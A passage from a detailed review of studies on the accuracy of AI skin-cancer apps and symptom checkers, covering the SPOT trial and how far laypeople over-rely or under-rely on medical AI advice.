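| Sangers, SkinVision | Clinics: suspicious lesions and harmless controls | Taken at the clinic | 2020 | Biopsy, or a dermatologist's diagnosis | 86.9% | 45.5% on suspicious lesions, 80.1% on controls |
| Basel, SkinVision | Researchers: every mole of 3 mm or more | Hospital staff | 6.8.1 | Biopsy (61 lesions) | 83% (5 of 6) | 60% |
| Basel, SkinVision | As above | Hospital staff | 6.8.1 | Dermatologist and two imaging systems | 41% | 83% |
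| Ghent, SkinVision | Patients worried about one or two lesions | Taken at the hospital | 2021–2023 | Biopsy of removed lesions | 83% | Not in SkinVision's reply |
| Graz, SkinScreener | Users | Users | Summer 2021 | Three dermatologists viewing the photo | 77% | 81% |
| Korea, ModelDerm (hospital cancers) | Hospitals | Doctors and professional photographers | Photos from 2001–2021 | Hospital diagnosis | 78% | – |
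| Korea, ModelDerm (public requests) | Users | Users | 2.5 years of requests | None; every alarm counted as false | – | 88% |

The sensitivities range from 41% to 87%, but much of that spread comes from what each study counted as a lesion the app should have flagged.

### Two specificities from one study

Sangers and colleagues tested 785 lesions in 372 patients, whose median age was 71. 418 of the lesions had looked suspicious, and the other 367 were harmless ones included as controls. The app flagged 86.9% of the cancers and precursors (95% confidence interval 82% to 91%). It cleared 80.1% of the controls but only 45.5% of the suspicious lesions that turned out to be harmless. The overall specificity of 70.4% combines these two rates, so including more controls would have raised it.

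On its page for healthcare professionals, SkinVision pairs the 86.9% sensitivity with the 80.1% specificity. The sensitivity mostly describes lesions that worried someone, while the specificity describes control lesions that looked harmless from the start. A flag from the app multiplies the odds of cancer by about 4.4 if the harmless spots that people check resemble the controls, but by only 1.6 if they resemble the suspicious lesions. Someone who opens the app because a mole has changed is probably closer to the second case.

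A change in the mix of harmless lesions can shift an app's specificity by 35 points, even with the same app in the same clinics. The gap is wider if only biopsied lesions count. Jahn and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 32.9% from this study, measured against biopsy results.

The app's sensitivity also seemed to depend on the phone, at 91% on an iPhone and 83% on an Android phone. If the two phones photographed similar lesions, this difference is acquisition shift. The app caught a larger share of cancers in skin folds than on smooth skin (93% against 84%) but also raised more false alarms there, which is consistent with a lower threshold for flagging lesions in folds.

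SkinVision paid for the study through an unrestricted grant and had no part in the design or analysis. Sangers and colleagues called the app's accuracy "far from perfect" but potentially promising.

### 224 alarms in Basel

Jahn and colleagues examined 114 patients at high risk of melanoma, about half of whom had already had the disease. Staff photographed every pigmented spot at least 3 mm wide and any smaller one that looked suspicious, for a total of 1,204 lesions. The app rated 224 of them (19%) as high risk. Dermatologists, who had examined the same lesions beforehand, found nine (0.7%) suspicious.

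The team removed 61 lesions, and six were melanomas. The app and the dermatologists had each flagged five of the six. With so few melanomas, the app's sensitivity of 83% has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to nearly 100%, so it is very weak evidence of how many melanomas the app would miss. The difference in false alarms is much clearer, because the dermatologists caught their five melanomas with nine alarms and the app with 224.

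Jahn and colleagues calculated from rounded percentages that the app raised alarms 27 times as often as the dermatologists (the counts give 25). They multiplied a typical figure of 9.6 removals per melanoma by 27 and warned that acting on the app alone might mean 259 removals for each melanoma found. Their own data suggest about 45, since the 224 alarms included at least five melanomas. That would still mean a lot of unnecessary surgery, but the app advises users to see a doctor, who would leave most of those moles alone.

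The app's sensitivity of 41% mostly measures how often it repeated other systems' false alarms, rather than the share of melanomas it caught. Under the combined standard, a lesion counted as benign only if a dermatologist and two whole-body imaging systems, each with its own AI, had all cleared it. They all cleared 1,129 lesions, and at least one of them flagged the other 75. The app flagged 31 of those 75, or 41%, but biopsies showed that at least 55 of the 75 were not melanomas. An app that flagged only the six melanomas would have had a sensitivity of 8%.

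By that standard, the app's specificity was 83% on lesions that everyone else considered harmless, close to its 80.1% on the Dutch controls. It fell to 60% on lesions that had looked bad enough to remove.

The Basel patients each had ten or eleven spots checked, and the app raised about two alarms per patient. SkinVision is meant for spots that concern the user, so few people would check that many. But the chance of at least one false alarm rises with every mole photographed, so even if the error rate for one picture seems tolerable, a user who photographs enough moles will almost certainly end up with a doctor's appointment.

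Hospital staff took the pictures, so these results don't show how well the app works on users' own photographs. There is also no matched result for version 6.8.1 from elsewhere, so we can't tell whether the app lost accuracy in Basel.

### Photographs from users in Austria and worldwide

Kränke and colleagues randomly selected photographs from 12,766 that SkinScreener users had taken with their own phones and submitted in the summer of 2021, and kept 1,428 after removing unsuitable ones. Three dermatologists rated the pictures without seeing the app's result. The app flagged 76.9% of the lesions that the dermatologists considered suspicious and cleared 80.9% of the rest, compared with 96.4% and 94.9% in the group's earlier clinic study.

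Sensitivity seems to drop by 20 points between the clinic and the home. Kränke and colleagues blame the pictures, which more often had artefacts or too much light, and this would be acquisition shift. They also found that scratched or reddish spots set off false alarms. But the lesions were also chosen differently, because dermatologists had picked those in the clinic study, mostly from high-risk patients.

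The reference standard also changed. In the clinic, the researchers had followed up unusual moles that they did not remove. At home nobody could examine the patient, so the dermatologists judged the lesions from photographs. They found about 307 of the 1,428 lesions suspicious, or 21%, which is surely far more than the number of cancers. The study therefore counted a miss when the app cleared a harmless mole that looked suspicious in the photograph.

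The senior dermatologist later reviewed the 71 lesions that the app had rated low risk against the panel's opinion, and agreed with the app on 22. Dropping those 22 would raise sensitivity to 83%. However, this reviewer could see the app's ratings and did not recheck the lesions on which the app and panel had agreed, so the review could only improve the app's score. The study also favoured the app by excluding pictures that were out of focus or showed lesions in skin folds, under hair or next to scars, though people take such pictures at home.

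The Graz figures are some evidence that accuracy falls at home, but they don't show by how much. Kränke and colleagues nevertheless concluded that such apps are "reliable for use by non-professionals". That is generous, because the app they tested cleared almost a quarter of the lesions that dermatologists wanted to see. One of the researchers worked for Medaia during the study, and another joined the company afterwards.

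Han and colleagues had a different way round the lack of diagnoses. Their Korean users sent ModelDerm 382,602 requests, and in 12.0% of them the algorithm put a cancer among its first three suggestions. Nobody knows which of those users had cancer, but the share of alarms depends on specificity in a simple way:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

If cancer is very rare among the requests, the first term is close to zero, and the share flagged is close to 1 − specificity. Han and colleagues therefore counted all the alarms as false and estimated the specificity at 88.0%. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but it lowers the estimate only slightly. If 1% of the requests had shown a cancer and the algorithm had caught 78% of those, its specificity would have been 88.7%.

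On hospital photographs of benign tumours, the same method of counting alarms gave a specificity of 93.0%. Undetected cancers among the users could explain the whole difference only if about 7% of the requests showed one, which is hard to believe. Users often recheck a lesion after an alarm, which would inflate the share of requests flagged. Even so, some of the fall is probably due to distribution shift, since people send in many things that a curated hospital collection leaves out.

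This method can't measure sensitivity, because a user whose cancer the algorithm missed looks the same as a healthy one. The 78.2% sensitivity comes from 4,250 hospital cases of cancer, photographed with professional cameras. The researchers cropped each picture by hand and excluded blurry or ambiguous ones, and they regard the result as an upper limit for real use. It also applies only if the user pays attention to all three of the algorithm's suggestions. The first suggestion was a cancer for only about 55% of the hospital pictures of cancers, and for 2.1% of the Korean requests. Much therefore depends on how a user interprets a list with "mole" first and "melanoma" third.

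### Ghent and the question of old versions

The Ghent study was closer to ordinary use in one respect. According to its registration details on Syfrah, it was open to adults who came to the dermatology department worried about one or two lesions. TrialX's *artificial intelligence based smartphone application* lists the qualifying signs, including a new or changing mole, a sore that doesn't heal and an "ugly duckling" mole that looks unlike the person's others.

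SkinVision called the sensitivity of 83% "a solid result" but objected to reading too much into the study. It said the data dated from 2021 to 2023, that it had updated the model several times since, and that sensitivity was around 90% in recent validations. It also pointed out that a university clinic sees unusual cases, that the researchers had photographed some areas its instructions rule out, such as hairy skin, and that they had mainly used one type of phone.

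Some of these objections are reasonable. Hard cases do lower specificity, as the Dutch study had shown. But new or changing moles also prompt people to download such an app, so the Ghent patients may resemble its users better than a random sample of the public would. Unless the app refuses to rate pictures of hairy skin, they are a fair test of the product, though not of the algorithm.

SkinVision now advertises a sensitivity of 91% to 96% and a specificity of 89%, but these are its own figures, and the independent evidence is for older software. De Carvalho and co-authors made the point about old versions in 2019, and it may be right again.

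The Ghent researchers also planned to estimate how the app would perform if 1% of users had skin cancer. At a sensitivity of 83%, it would miss about 2 of the 10 cancers among 1,000 users. SkinVision did not give the specificity in its reply, but the two Dutch values suggest a range. At a specificity of 80.1%, the app would raise about 197 false alarms, and about 4% of all its alarms would be correct. At 45.5%, it would raise about 540 false alarms, and about 1.5% of all its alarms would be correct.

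Others have tested more recent software, with mixed results. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *KI-basierte Apps zur Hautkrebserkennung noch zu unzuverlässig* (2026) reports a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* of ten AI skin apps, none of which reached both 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The ten apps are only part of the market, since the European review had counted 38 in May.

Better models exist, at least in research. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) describes a study in which a foundation model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than experts. Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. The study does not show whether consumer apps perform as well as this model.

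### What insurance claims showed

Testing a skin app on pictures can't show whether it does any good, so researchers have to follow the people who use it. Those people might have seen a doctor anyway, in which case even an accurate app would make no difference. The app might also help despite being inaccurate, by getting them to look at their skin.

Dutch health insurers had paid for SkinVision since 2019, which made the Netherlands a convenient place to study the app. By 2021, 2.2 million insured people could use it for free, and about 1% of them had, according to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor et al., 2023) compared the insurance claims of 18,960 users with those of 56,880 matched non-users.

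Claims for skin cancers and precursors were more common among the users, at 6.0% against 4.6%, which SkinVision presents as a 32% increase. The difference was much larger for benign tumours and moles, at 5.9% against 1.7%, and most of these claims were for moles. Per 1,000 people, the users had 14 more claims for cancers or precursors and 42 more for benign tumours or moles.

The users had chosen to download the app, so the extra cancers and extra moles found among them may not all be due to the app. Someone who has noticed a bleeding spot is more likely to install a skin cancer app, and also more likely to have skin cancer. People who worry about their moles are likely to show them to a doctor with or without an app. Marlies Wakkee of Erasmus MC, who worked on the study, said that the users included a group who were simply very worried about their skin.

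Smak Gregoor and colleagues partly checked this. Claims for skin problems unrelated to the app were nearly the same in both groups (odds ratio 1.1), so the users were not people who took every skin complaint to a dermatologist. But the check would not detect users who were anxious about melanoma and relaxed about eczema.

### The SPOT trial

In a randomized trial, participants are assigned to use the app or not at random, so worried people should end up in both groups in equal proportion. Wakkee's team invited about 226,000 adults insured with DSW, a Dutch non-profit company, and 19,009 joined between August and December 2021. The trial, *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT* (SPOT), offered three-fifths of the participants free use of SkinVision for 12 months, while the other two-fifths had ordinary care. Participants knew which group they were in. The investigators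 designed the trial, and DSW and SkinVision paid for it.

The trial's main analysis compared care for skin lesions after 12 months. It counted all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, even if they never opened the app.

| After 12 months | Offered the app | Ordinary care | Difference | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any skin cancer | 2.66% | 2.27% | +0.4 points (95% CI −0.07 to 0.85) | .10 |
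| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% | −0.05 points | .68 |
| Skin cancer or precursor | 6.9% | 6.3% | +0.6 points | .23 |
| Care for benign lesions | 3.9% | 2.6% | +1.3 points (95% CI 0.7 to 1.7) | < .001 |
| Mean cost per participant | €63 | €47 | +€16 | < .001 |

(MDedge labels the third row as precursors alone. But the two percentages average out at the 6.7% that it gives for cancers and precursors among all participants, so they are probably the combined figures.)

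The app group clearly received more care for harmless lesions and had more surgery. It also had about 4 more cancer diagnoses per 1,000 people, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly fewer diagnoses to 8 or 9 more. MDedge reports that people with the app were "no more likely" to receive a cancer diagnosis, while the preprint describes a modest trend towards more diagnoses. The preprint's wording is closer to the data, although "trend" slightly overstates the evidence.

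If the difference is real, then for each additional cancer found, about three more people were treated for something benign and costs rose by about €4,000. That might be justified for an early melanoma, but less easily for a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma that a doctor would have found the following year. The trial found no sign of additional melanomas.

It also does not show that there were none. The percentages correspond to roughly 30 melanomas in the app group and 24 in the smaller control group. With so few cases, the true effect could be anything from half as many melanomas to about 40% more. The count of diagnoses also omits the most important fact about a melanoma, its depth at removal. An app could save lives by getting the same number of melanomas treated sooner.

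### Why SPOT found so little

Wakkee said the team had expected more cancers in the app group and was "a bit flabbergasted" by the result. She attributed it to an unusually motivated control group. Its members knew the trial was about detecting skin cancer, and the researchers had told them to see their general practitioner about any lesion that worried them. Among all trial participants, 6.7% were diagnosed with skin cancer or a precursor, compared with 2.4% of the people who had ignored the invitation.

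That comparison can't separate people whom the trial prompted to see a doctor from people who joined because they already had a suspicious spot. Either way, randomization kept the two groups comparable, so the trial fairly measures what the app adds for people who already pay attention to their skin and have a doctor to go to. That is a narrower question than the team had hoped to answer. The app may add more for people who don't pay attention to their skin and have no doctor, but only 8% of those invited took part, and the least attentive presumably ignored the invitation.

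The result also depends on how many people used the app. Participants who never opened it still count in the app group, which narrows the difference between the two groups. If only half of the app group had used it, and the offer had no effect on the rest, a difference of 0.4 percentage points across the whole group would mean 0.8 points among users.

This makes it harder to reconcile SPOT with the claims study. The odds of care for a benign lesion were 3.7 times as high among app users in the claims study, but only about 1.5 times as high in the trial's app group. Worried users could account for much of the larger figure, and a randomized trial would be expected to reveal that. But everyone in the claims study's app group had used the app, which would also produce a larger figure. The two studies don't really conflict on cancers, because the upper end of SPOT's confidence interval is a 37%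 increase, above the 32% in the claims study.

Participants used SkinVision in 2021 and 2022, so the company's objection about old versions applies here too. A more sensitive model would have made little difference to the melanoma result, because raising sensitivity from 83% to 90% means catching two more melanomas out of 30, far too few to detect in a trial of this size. Raising specificity from 80% to the 89% that SkinVision now advertises might have mattered more, because it would cut false alarms by almost half and might reduce the extra care for benign lesions.

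SPOT didn't measure the app's accuracy, so it can't show that accuracy fell outside the laboratory, although it is likely to be cited at times as proof that a skin app fails there. With cancer this rare, an app that worked as well at home as in the Dutch clinics would still send many more people to the doctor with harmless spots than with cancers. The trial may have found no clear gain in cancers detected because the app missed lesions, but also because people didn't use it or ignored its advice, or because the control group found its cancers without it.

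### Plans for more targeted use

The SPOT researchers concluded that offering the app to the whole country, at the accuracy it had, was not the best strategy, and that people at higher risk might benefit more. A larger share of alarms would be correct in a higher-risk group because the disease is more common there. But high-risk patients also tend to have many odd-looking moles, and the app raised 224 alarms in such patients in Basel.

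The team also wants to test the app on people who are already worried about a spot and are deciding whether to see a doctor. This would change the app's purpose from finding overlooked cancers to sparing people unnecessary appointments. It would then matter much more that low-risk results were right and that people acted on them.

In SPOT's second phase, both groups received free access to the app for 12 months, followed by another 24 months of observation. This should provide more cancers to count and show whether people keep using the app. However, because both groups received access, the later results can only compare getting the app at once with getting it a year later.

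Wakkee presented the results in Prague in 2026. Audience members asked whether such apps might work better if clinicians used them, and she replied that clinicians would need more advanced technology than this app. Even so, ICT&health's *AI-huidcheck beschikbaar voor bijna 3.000 huisartsen* reported in October 2026 that nearly 3,000 Dutch general practitioners could add SkinVision's skin check to their patient-record software. A doctor who examines the patient can overrule a false alarm, which a user at home can't do, but the patients and photographs will differ from those in any of the studies so far.

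SkinVision is also planning a pivotal trial in the United States, the kind on which a regulator bases its decision. The company says the trial is meant to support clearance by the Food and Drug Administration and to validate the app in the American population. Its page for healthcare professionals also lists a planned project to collect data on skin types IV to VI.

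## Whether users follow the advice, 2019 to 2026

The SPOT trial may have found no clear gain in cancers because people ignored the app's advice. To study how people respond to such advice, researchers have mostly asked them what they would do, and have much less often recorded what they did.

### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement, or a doctor, would have done better. To measure it, a researcher asks people to judge a case, shows them the advice and asks them to judge the case again. The people who matter are those who were right at first and then received wrong advice:

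over-reliance = those who switched to the wrong advice ÷ those who were right at first and got wrong advice

Under-reliance is the reverse error, which is keeping a wrong judgement despite right advice:

under-reliance = those who kept their wrong judgement ÷ those who were wrong at first and got right advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used equivalent measures on physicians who answered medical questions with and without an LLM. When the physicians were right and the LLM was wrong, they switched to its answer about 35% of the time. When they were wrong and the LLM was right, they kept their own answer about 36% of the time.

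A trust score can't replace the over-reliance or under-reliance rate, because it doesn't measure whether the advice was right. Suppose two apps each contradict the first answers of 200 users, 100 of whom were right and 100 wrong. With the first app, 20 of the users who were right switch to the wrong answer, and 80 of those who were wrong switch to the right one. With the second app, 80 of those who were right and 20 of those who were wrong switch. Each app persuades 100 users, and both groups might well give an average trust score of 5 out of 7. But over-reliance and under-reliance are both 20% for the first app and 80% for the second. After the advice, 160 of the first app's users are right, compared with 40 of the second's.

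Attitude surveys have the same limitation. In the British survey by El-Osta and colleagues, 79% of respondents said they trusted the triage advice of symptom checkers. Whether that trust is good depends on how often the advice is right and whether people notice when it isn't.

### Reassurance from skin apps

A skin app can save doctors' time only if people with harmless spots believe a low-risk result and stay at home. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues tested this in *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* (2023) with 50 patients at three Dutch general practices. The patients, who had already contacted their doctor about a suspicious spot, used SkinVision before their appointment and said how the result would affect their need to go.

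The app gave a low-risk rating to 28 of the 35 lesions that turned out to be benign. Of those 28 patients, 15 (54%) said they would be reassured and cancel the visit. The other 13 said they would still go or did not say, so nearly half of the correct low-risk ratings might not have prevented a visit.

Smak Gregoor and colleagues estimated that the average Dutch general practitioner has about 177 consultations a year for benign skin lesions. If the app cleared the lesion in 80% of these cases and 54% of the reassured patients cancelled their appointments, each doctor would have about 76 fewer visits a year. But 24 of the 50 patients needed help to use the app, and in four other cases even the researcher could not get a result.

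These were also only stated intentions, and people about to attend an appointment can say they would cancel it without having to do so. One person who declined to join the study came closer to showing real behaviour. This person had already used the app, received a low-risk rating and decided there was no longer a reason to see the doctor.

The same reassurance would be harmful after a false negative. An app with 87% sensitivity misses 13 of every 100 cancers. If 54% of those patients also cancelled, about seven cancers would go unexamined. The pilot can't show whether they would cancel, because it had only one false negative. That patient, who had an actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch), would still have gone to the doctor. SkinVision funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis. MDedge reports that Wakkee's team is now studying what people actually do after a low-risk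 result.

*Effect Of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust* (Swain, Masic and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people are more willing to follow an app when a dermatologist is involved. The researchers showed 879 Dutch adults four simulated results, each giving a high or low risk and coming from either AI alone or AI supervised by a dermatologist. They also randomly assigned participants to imagine using the app out of concern or out of curiosity.

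Average trust was 77 out of 100 for the supervised advice and 66 for the AI alone. The odds that people intended to follow the advice were 1.7 times as high with supervision. The odds were also 2.9 times as high for high-risk results as for low-risk ones, and this difference was larger among people who imagined being concerned. People were more willing to act on a high-risk result than on a low-risk one, which limits the harm from false negatives but also the number of visits an app can prevent.

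The experiment doesn't measure over-reliance, because there was no real lesion for the results on the screen to be right or wrong about. If supervision makes the advice more accurate, people have good reason to trust it more. But advertising SkinVision as supervised could also raise trust in its clear low-risk results, which its dermatologists don't review. The experiment also sampled a narrow group. The participants belonged to a hospital's patient panel, their average age was 62, and 21% had already had skin cancer. Two-thirds of the panel's members did not take part.

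People also say they would pay more for a skin check if a dermatologist were involved. In a Dutch survey of 1,953 people, reported in the European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input*, the median respondent would pay €5 for a check by AI alone, €20 if a dermatologist took part remotely and €50 for a visit in person. Some of those who offered little distrusted AI, but others thought health care should be free, so willingness to pay is a poor guide to whether people would follow the advice.

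### When a symptom checker contradicts the user

The clearest demonstration of over-reliance comes from an experiment with a mock symptom checker. In *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022) asked 494 Americans without professional medical training whether a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes needed health care or could look after himself. The symptom checker then gave each participant the opposite answer, and they decided again.

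The man had athlete's foot, and self-care was the right answer. Of the 307 participants who had chosen it, 235 (77%) switched when the app wrongly told them to see a professional. Of the 187 who had wrongly chosen health care, 149 (80%) switched when the app recommended self-care. The other 20% under-relied on the app, keeping their wrong answer. Of the 34 people who had said they were completely certain, 19 switched. Average trust in the app was 4.5 out of 7 both in the group given wrong advice and in the group given correct advice.

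A picture of a doctor or a symbol for AI on the screen made no detectable difference. Participants may have accepted the mistaken advice because seeing a doctor about athlete's foot wastes some time at worst. They might have resisted advice to stay at home with chest pain. They also judged only one case, chosen because people tend to disagree about it, and were not deciding about an illness of their own.

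Kopka and colleagues cite real-world studies in which people were harder to persuade. In one, only a minority of users went to an emergency department when a symptom checker advised it. In another, most patients who tried a checker in a clinic's waiting room kept to their original judgement. Having already made the trip probably made them less open to advice about whether it was necessary.

A later randomized trial by the Berlin group, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, used real products and more varied cases. The 27 cases were based on descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Each of 600 participants judged one case, saw advice from either Ada or ChatGPT, and then judged the case again. The share of correct decisions rose from 53% to 65% with Ada and stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT.

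Nearly all of Ada's gain came from cases suitable for self-care, where correct decisions rose from 13% to 37%. ChatGPT's advice reduced correct decisions on these cases from 16% to 8%. Of the 50 people who changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT's answer, 39 chose more urgent care. These results date from March 2024, and current chatbots are much more capable.

Among people who were right at first and received wrong advice, 8 of 29 (28%) switched to Ada's answer and 14 of 36 (39%) to ChatGPT's. The 95% confidence intervals for these over-reliance rates overlap widely, at about 13% to 47% for Ada and 23% to 57% for ChatGPT, so the trial can't show that one misled people more easily than the other.

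The under-reliance figures are less usable because the published counts are inconsistent. The article reports that 63 of 170 people who were initially wrong accepted Ada's correct advice, but only 141 people in that group were initially wrong. For ChatGPT, it gives 38 of 52 as 57%, but the correct figure is 73%. It also reports that 50 people changed their minds, but if 38 had moved to the right answer and 14 to the wrong one, the total would be 52.

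The overall results allow a rough estimate of under-reliance on Ada. *Technology-Supported Self-Triage Decision Making*, the trial's preprint by Kopka, Wang and colleagues, reports that Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases. About 80 people should therefore have started with a wrong judgement and seen right advice. The number of correct decisions rose by 34 even though Ada misled eight people, so at least 42 people must have switched to the right answer. At most 57 can have done so, given how many changed their minds at all. Under-reliance was therefore probably between 30% and 50%.

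| Study | Who judged the cases | Source of advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kopka and colleagues (2022) | Laypeople | Mock app, one case | 77% (235 of 307) | 20% (38 of 187) |
| *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* | Laypeople | Ada | 28% (8 of 29) | Roughly 30% to 50% (estimate) |
| *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* | Laypeople | ChatGPT | 39% (14 of 36) | Counts inconsistent |
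| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | Physicians | LLM | 35% | 36% |

Both errors are common, and over-reliance varies so much with the task that a single figure for how much people trust apps would be of little use. People using the mock app had two choices, and its advice always contradicted theirs. Participants in the later trial had three choices, and the advice they received often confirmed their first judgement.

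In both lay studies, participants saw a finished results screen instead of describing symptoms themselves. This kept the advice the same for everyone, but it removed the step at which a user might lose patience or enter something wrong. The Berlin group also interviewed 24 people who used Ada or ChatGPT themselves. Some disregarded answers that were generic or that did not account for something they had entered. Others became confused when the advice contradicted their own view, and decided to see a doctor quickly to be safe. A simple count of switches can miss people in this second group, who neither followed the advice nor kept their first judgement.

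### Planned and actual care in Portugal

Several studies have recorded what users intended to do before and after using a symptom checker. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) cites a Portuguese insurance plan in which 23% of users changed what they intended to do, and an Australian service that redirected 55% of people who had intended to go to an emergency department. Neither study checked whether people followed through and whether the care they received was appropriate.

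Cotte and colleagues checked whether users followed Ada's advice. They studied people who used Ada through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network, between November 2023 and October 2024. Participants said what they planned to do before the assessment and again after reading the report. The researchers then searched CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed participants who had none.

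The table gives the share of people at each level of care. The first two columns cover everyone who stated a plan both times, and the last two cover those whose later care the researchers could establish.

| Level of care | Plan before Ada (1,338 people) | Plan after Ada (same people) | Plan before Ada (717 people) | Actual care (same people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 53.0% | 57.3% | 49.7% | 29.8% |
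| Primary care | 17.8% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Emergency care | 9.4% | 10.8% | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 12.6% | 5.0% | 13.0% | – |

After reading the report, a third of the participants changed their plans. The changes largely cancelled out, except that fewer people were unsure and slightly more wanted a specialist. The large move from specialists to primary care came later. Only 45% of people ended up with the level of care they had chosen just after the assessment, so studies that measure only intentions may be a poor guide to what people do.

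The later move probably happened partly because the app showed people buttons for booking care, including video consultations, after they had stated their second plan. A same-day appointment may persuade someone who still wants a specialist after reading a list of possible conditions. Cotte and colleagues had no data on who clicked the buttons, so they attribute the change to the app as a whole and not to Ada's advice alone.

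Ada Health's *Care utilization* page advertises that 38.5% of patients who had planned an emergency visit chose less urgent care "after a single Ada assessment". The figure is correct, at 37 of 96 people, but 93 people who had not planned an emergency visit made one, so the total rose from 96 planned visits to 152 actual ones. Some of the extra visits were probably necessary, since symptoms can get worse within two weeks and the app may have alerted people to something serious. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of the changes in either direction would have happened anyway.

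Three CUF doctors judged which level of care would have been appropriate, without knowing what Ada had advised. Among people who didn't go to an emergency department, 30% initially planned appropriate care and 64% received appropriate care. Only 35% had an appropriate plan right after the assessment, so most of the improvement also came after they had read Ada's report. The article doesn't separate results by whether each person's first plan and Ada's advice were right, so we can't calculate over-reliance or under-reliance.

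The doctors also assessed 29 of the 37 people who had given up a planned emergency visit, and agreed that 27 of them did not need one. They thought the other two did need emergency care. One had pneumonia and the other had a suspected broken wrist. Ada had recommended emergency care for both, but they went elsewhere.

The study's participants were a small and unusual subset of the users invited. CUF's app invited 33,746 users, of whom 16,159 completed an assessment, but only 4,812 answered the second question about their plans. Of the users invited, 1,470 enrolled, and the researchers learned what 721 of them did, about 2% of those invited. Enrolment required sharing the report with a CUF doctor, which someone planning to stay at home has little reason to do. Among all users who completed an assessment, the share planning to manage at home rose from 13.7% before it to 16.9% after, while in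 the study group the share barely changed.

The study has the least evidence about people who stayed at home. Only 50 of the 721 did so, and the doctors could not judge whether that was safe because there were no notes to review. The results would also leave out anyone Ada had wrongly reassured who then did not answer the email.

Six of the 11 authors, including the one who ran the statistical analysis, worked for Ada Health. Germany's research ministry paid for the study, and a CUF statistician independently audited the analysis. These are stronger safeguards against bias than most company studies have, although CUF also had an interest in the success of its own app.

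### Chatbot answers of low accuracy

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether laypeople can recognize a poor medical answer (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024). They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, a site where physicians reply to the public, and had GPT-3, an early LLM, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI's answers. The researchers then selected 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers written by doctors.

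In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, and were right about half the time. In another, 96 people rated answers without knowing the source. They considered 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. On a five-point scale, their tendency to follow the advice averaged 4.0 for accurate AI answers, 3.9 for inaccurate ones and 3.7 for doctors' answers, differences that could have been due to chance. Labeling the answers with a supposed author had little effect overall.

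The experiment supports the claim that poor answers can look good to laypeople. It doesn't measure over-reliance, because participants only imagined being the patient and never gave their own judgement before reading the answer. Answers counted as "low accuracy" if most of the physicians rated their accuracy as "maybe" or worse, so the group probably included vague answers as well as dangerous ones. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a further test, physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower than the doctors', while those who didn't know rated the two about equally. Some answers in the low-accuracy group may therefore have been more accurate than the ratings suggested.

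Laypeople did rather better in a 2025 survey reported in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The survey showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges, five of which contained wrong advice. Participants rated their trust about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong. Still, 36% accepted wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision, compared with 11% for wrong advice about heartburn. No clinician had checked which answers were wrong. An AI had also written the exchanges on request, so the errors may have been more obvious than those a chatbot makes by accident.

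Almost no studies have observed what people do after consulting a chatbot about real symptoms. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, notes that studies of adherence and care-seeking mostly measure intentions. The closest substitute is asking people what they have done. In the Polish survey *Generative AI use before medical visits*, 144 of 519 people who had used AI before a consultation (28%) said they had at some point skipped a visit because the AI suggested they didn't need one. A Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that 22% had postponed a visit because AI reassured them and 25% had sought care because AI recommended it.

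These answers suggest that chatbots lead some people to seek care and others to skip it. Neither survey could establish whether the skipped visits had been necessary, so the answers aren't evidence of over-reliance. Someone who stayed at home with a cold on a chatbot's advice, for example, made the right choice. The Polish survey also recruited through social media, so it may have over-represented heavy users of AI.

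American survey findings show that about eight in ten adults had turned to a health professional for information in the past year, and about three in ten to AI. PBS presents this as reassuring, but a person who saw a doctor once that year may also have skipped a visit that mattered. People can rely too little on chatbots too, and users in a large Oxford trial dropped correct suggestions the chatbot had made.

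### Disclaimers

Most chatbots carry a short warning that they can make mistakes. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, seven of the 15 exchanges included a disclaimer, and its effect on people's willingness to seek a second opinion varied between exchanges. This is weak evidence for or against disclaimers, because their wording differed and the exchanges with and without them also differed in accuracy and tone. Everyone saw the same exchanges, so there was no randomized comparison.

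In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 500 people. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four groups first read cards about the risks of LLMs. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of why those risks arise. Everyone then viewed the same five chatbot conversations.

The cards lowered trust moderately (by 0.45 standard deviations), and health-specific ones lowered it further. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. People who knew more about AI gained confidence, while those who tend to avoid analytical thinking lost some.

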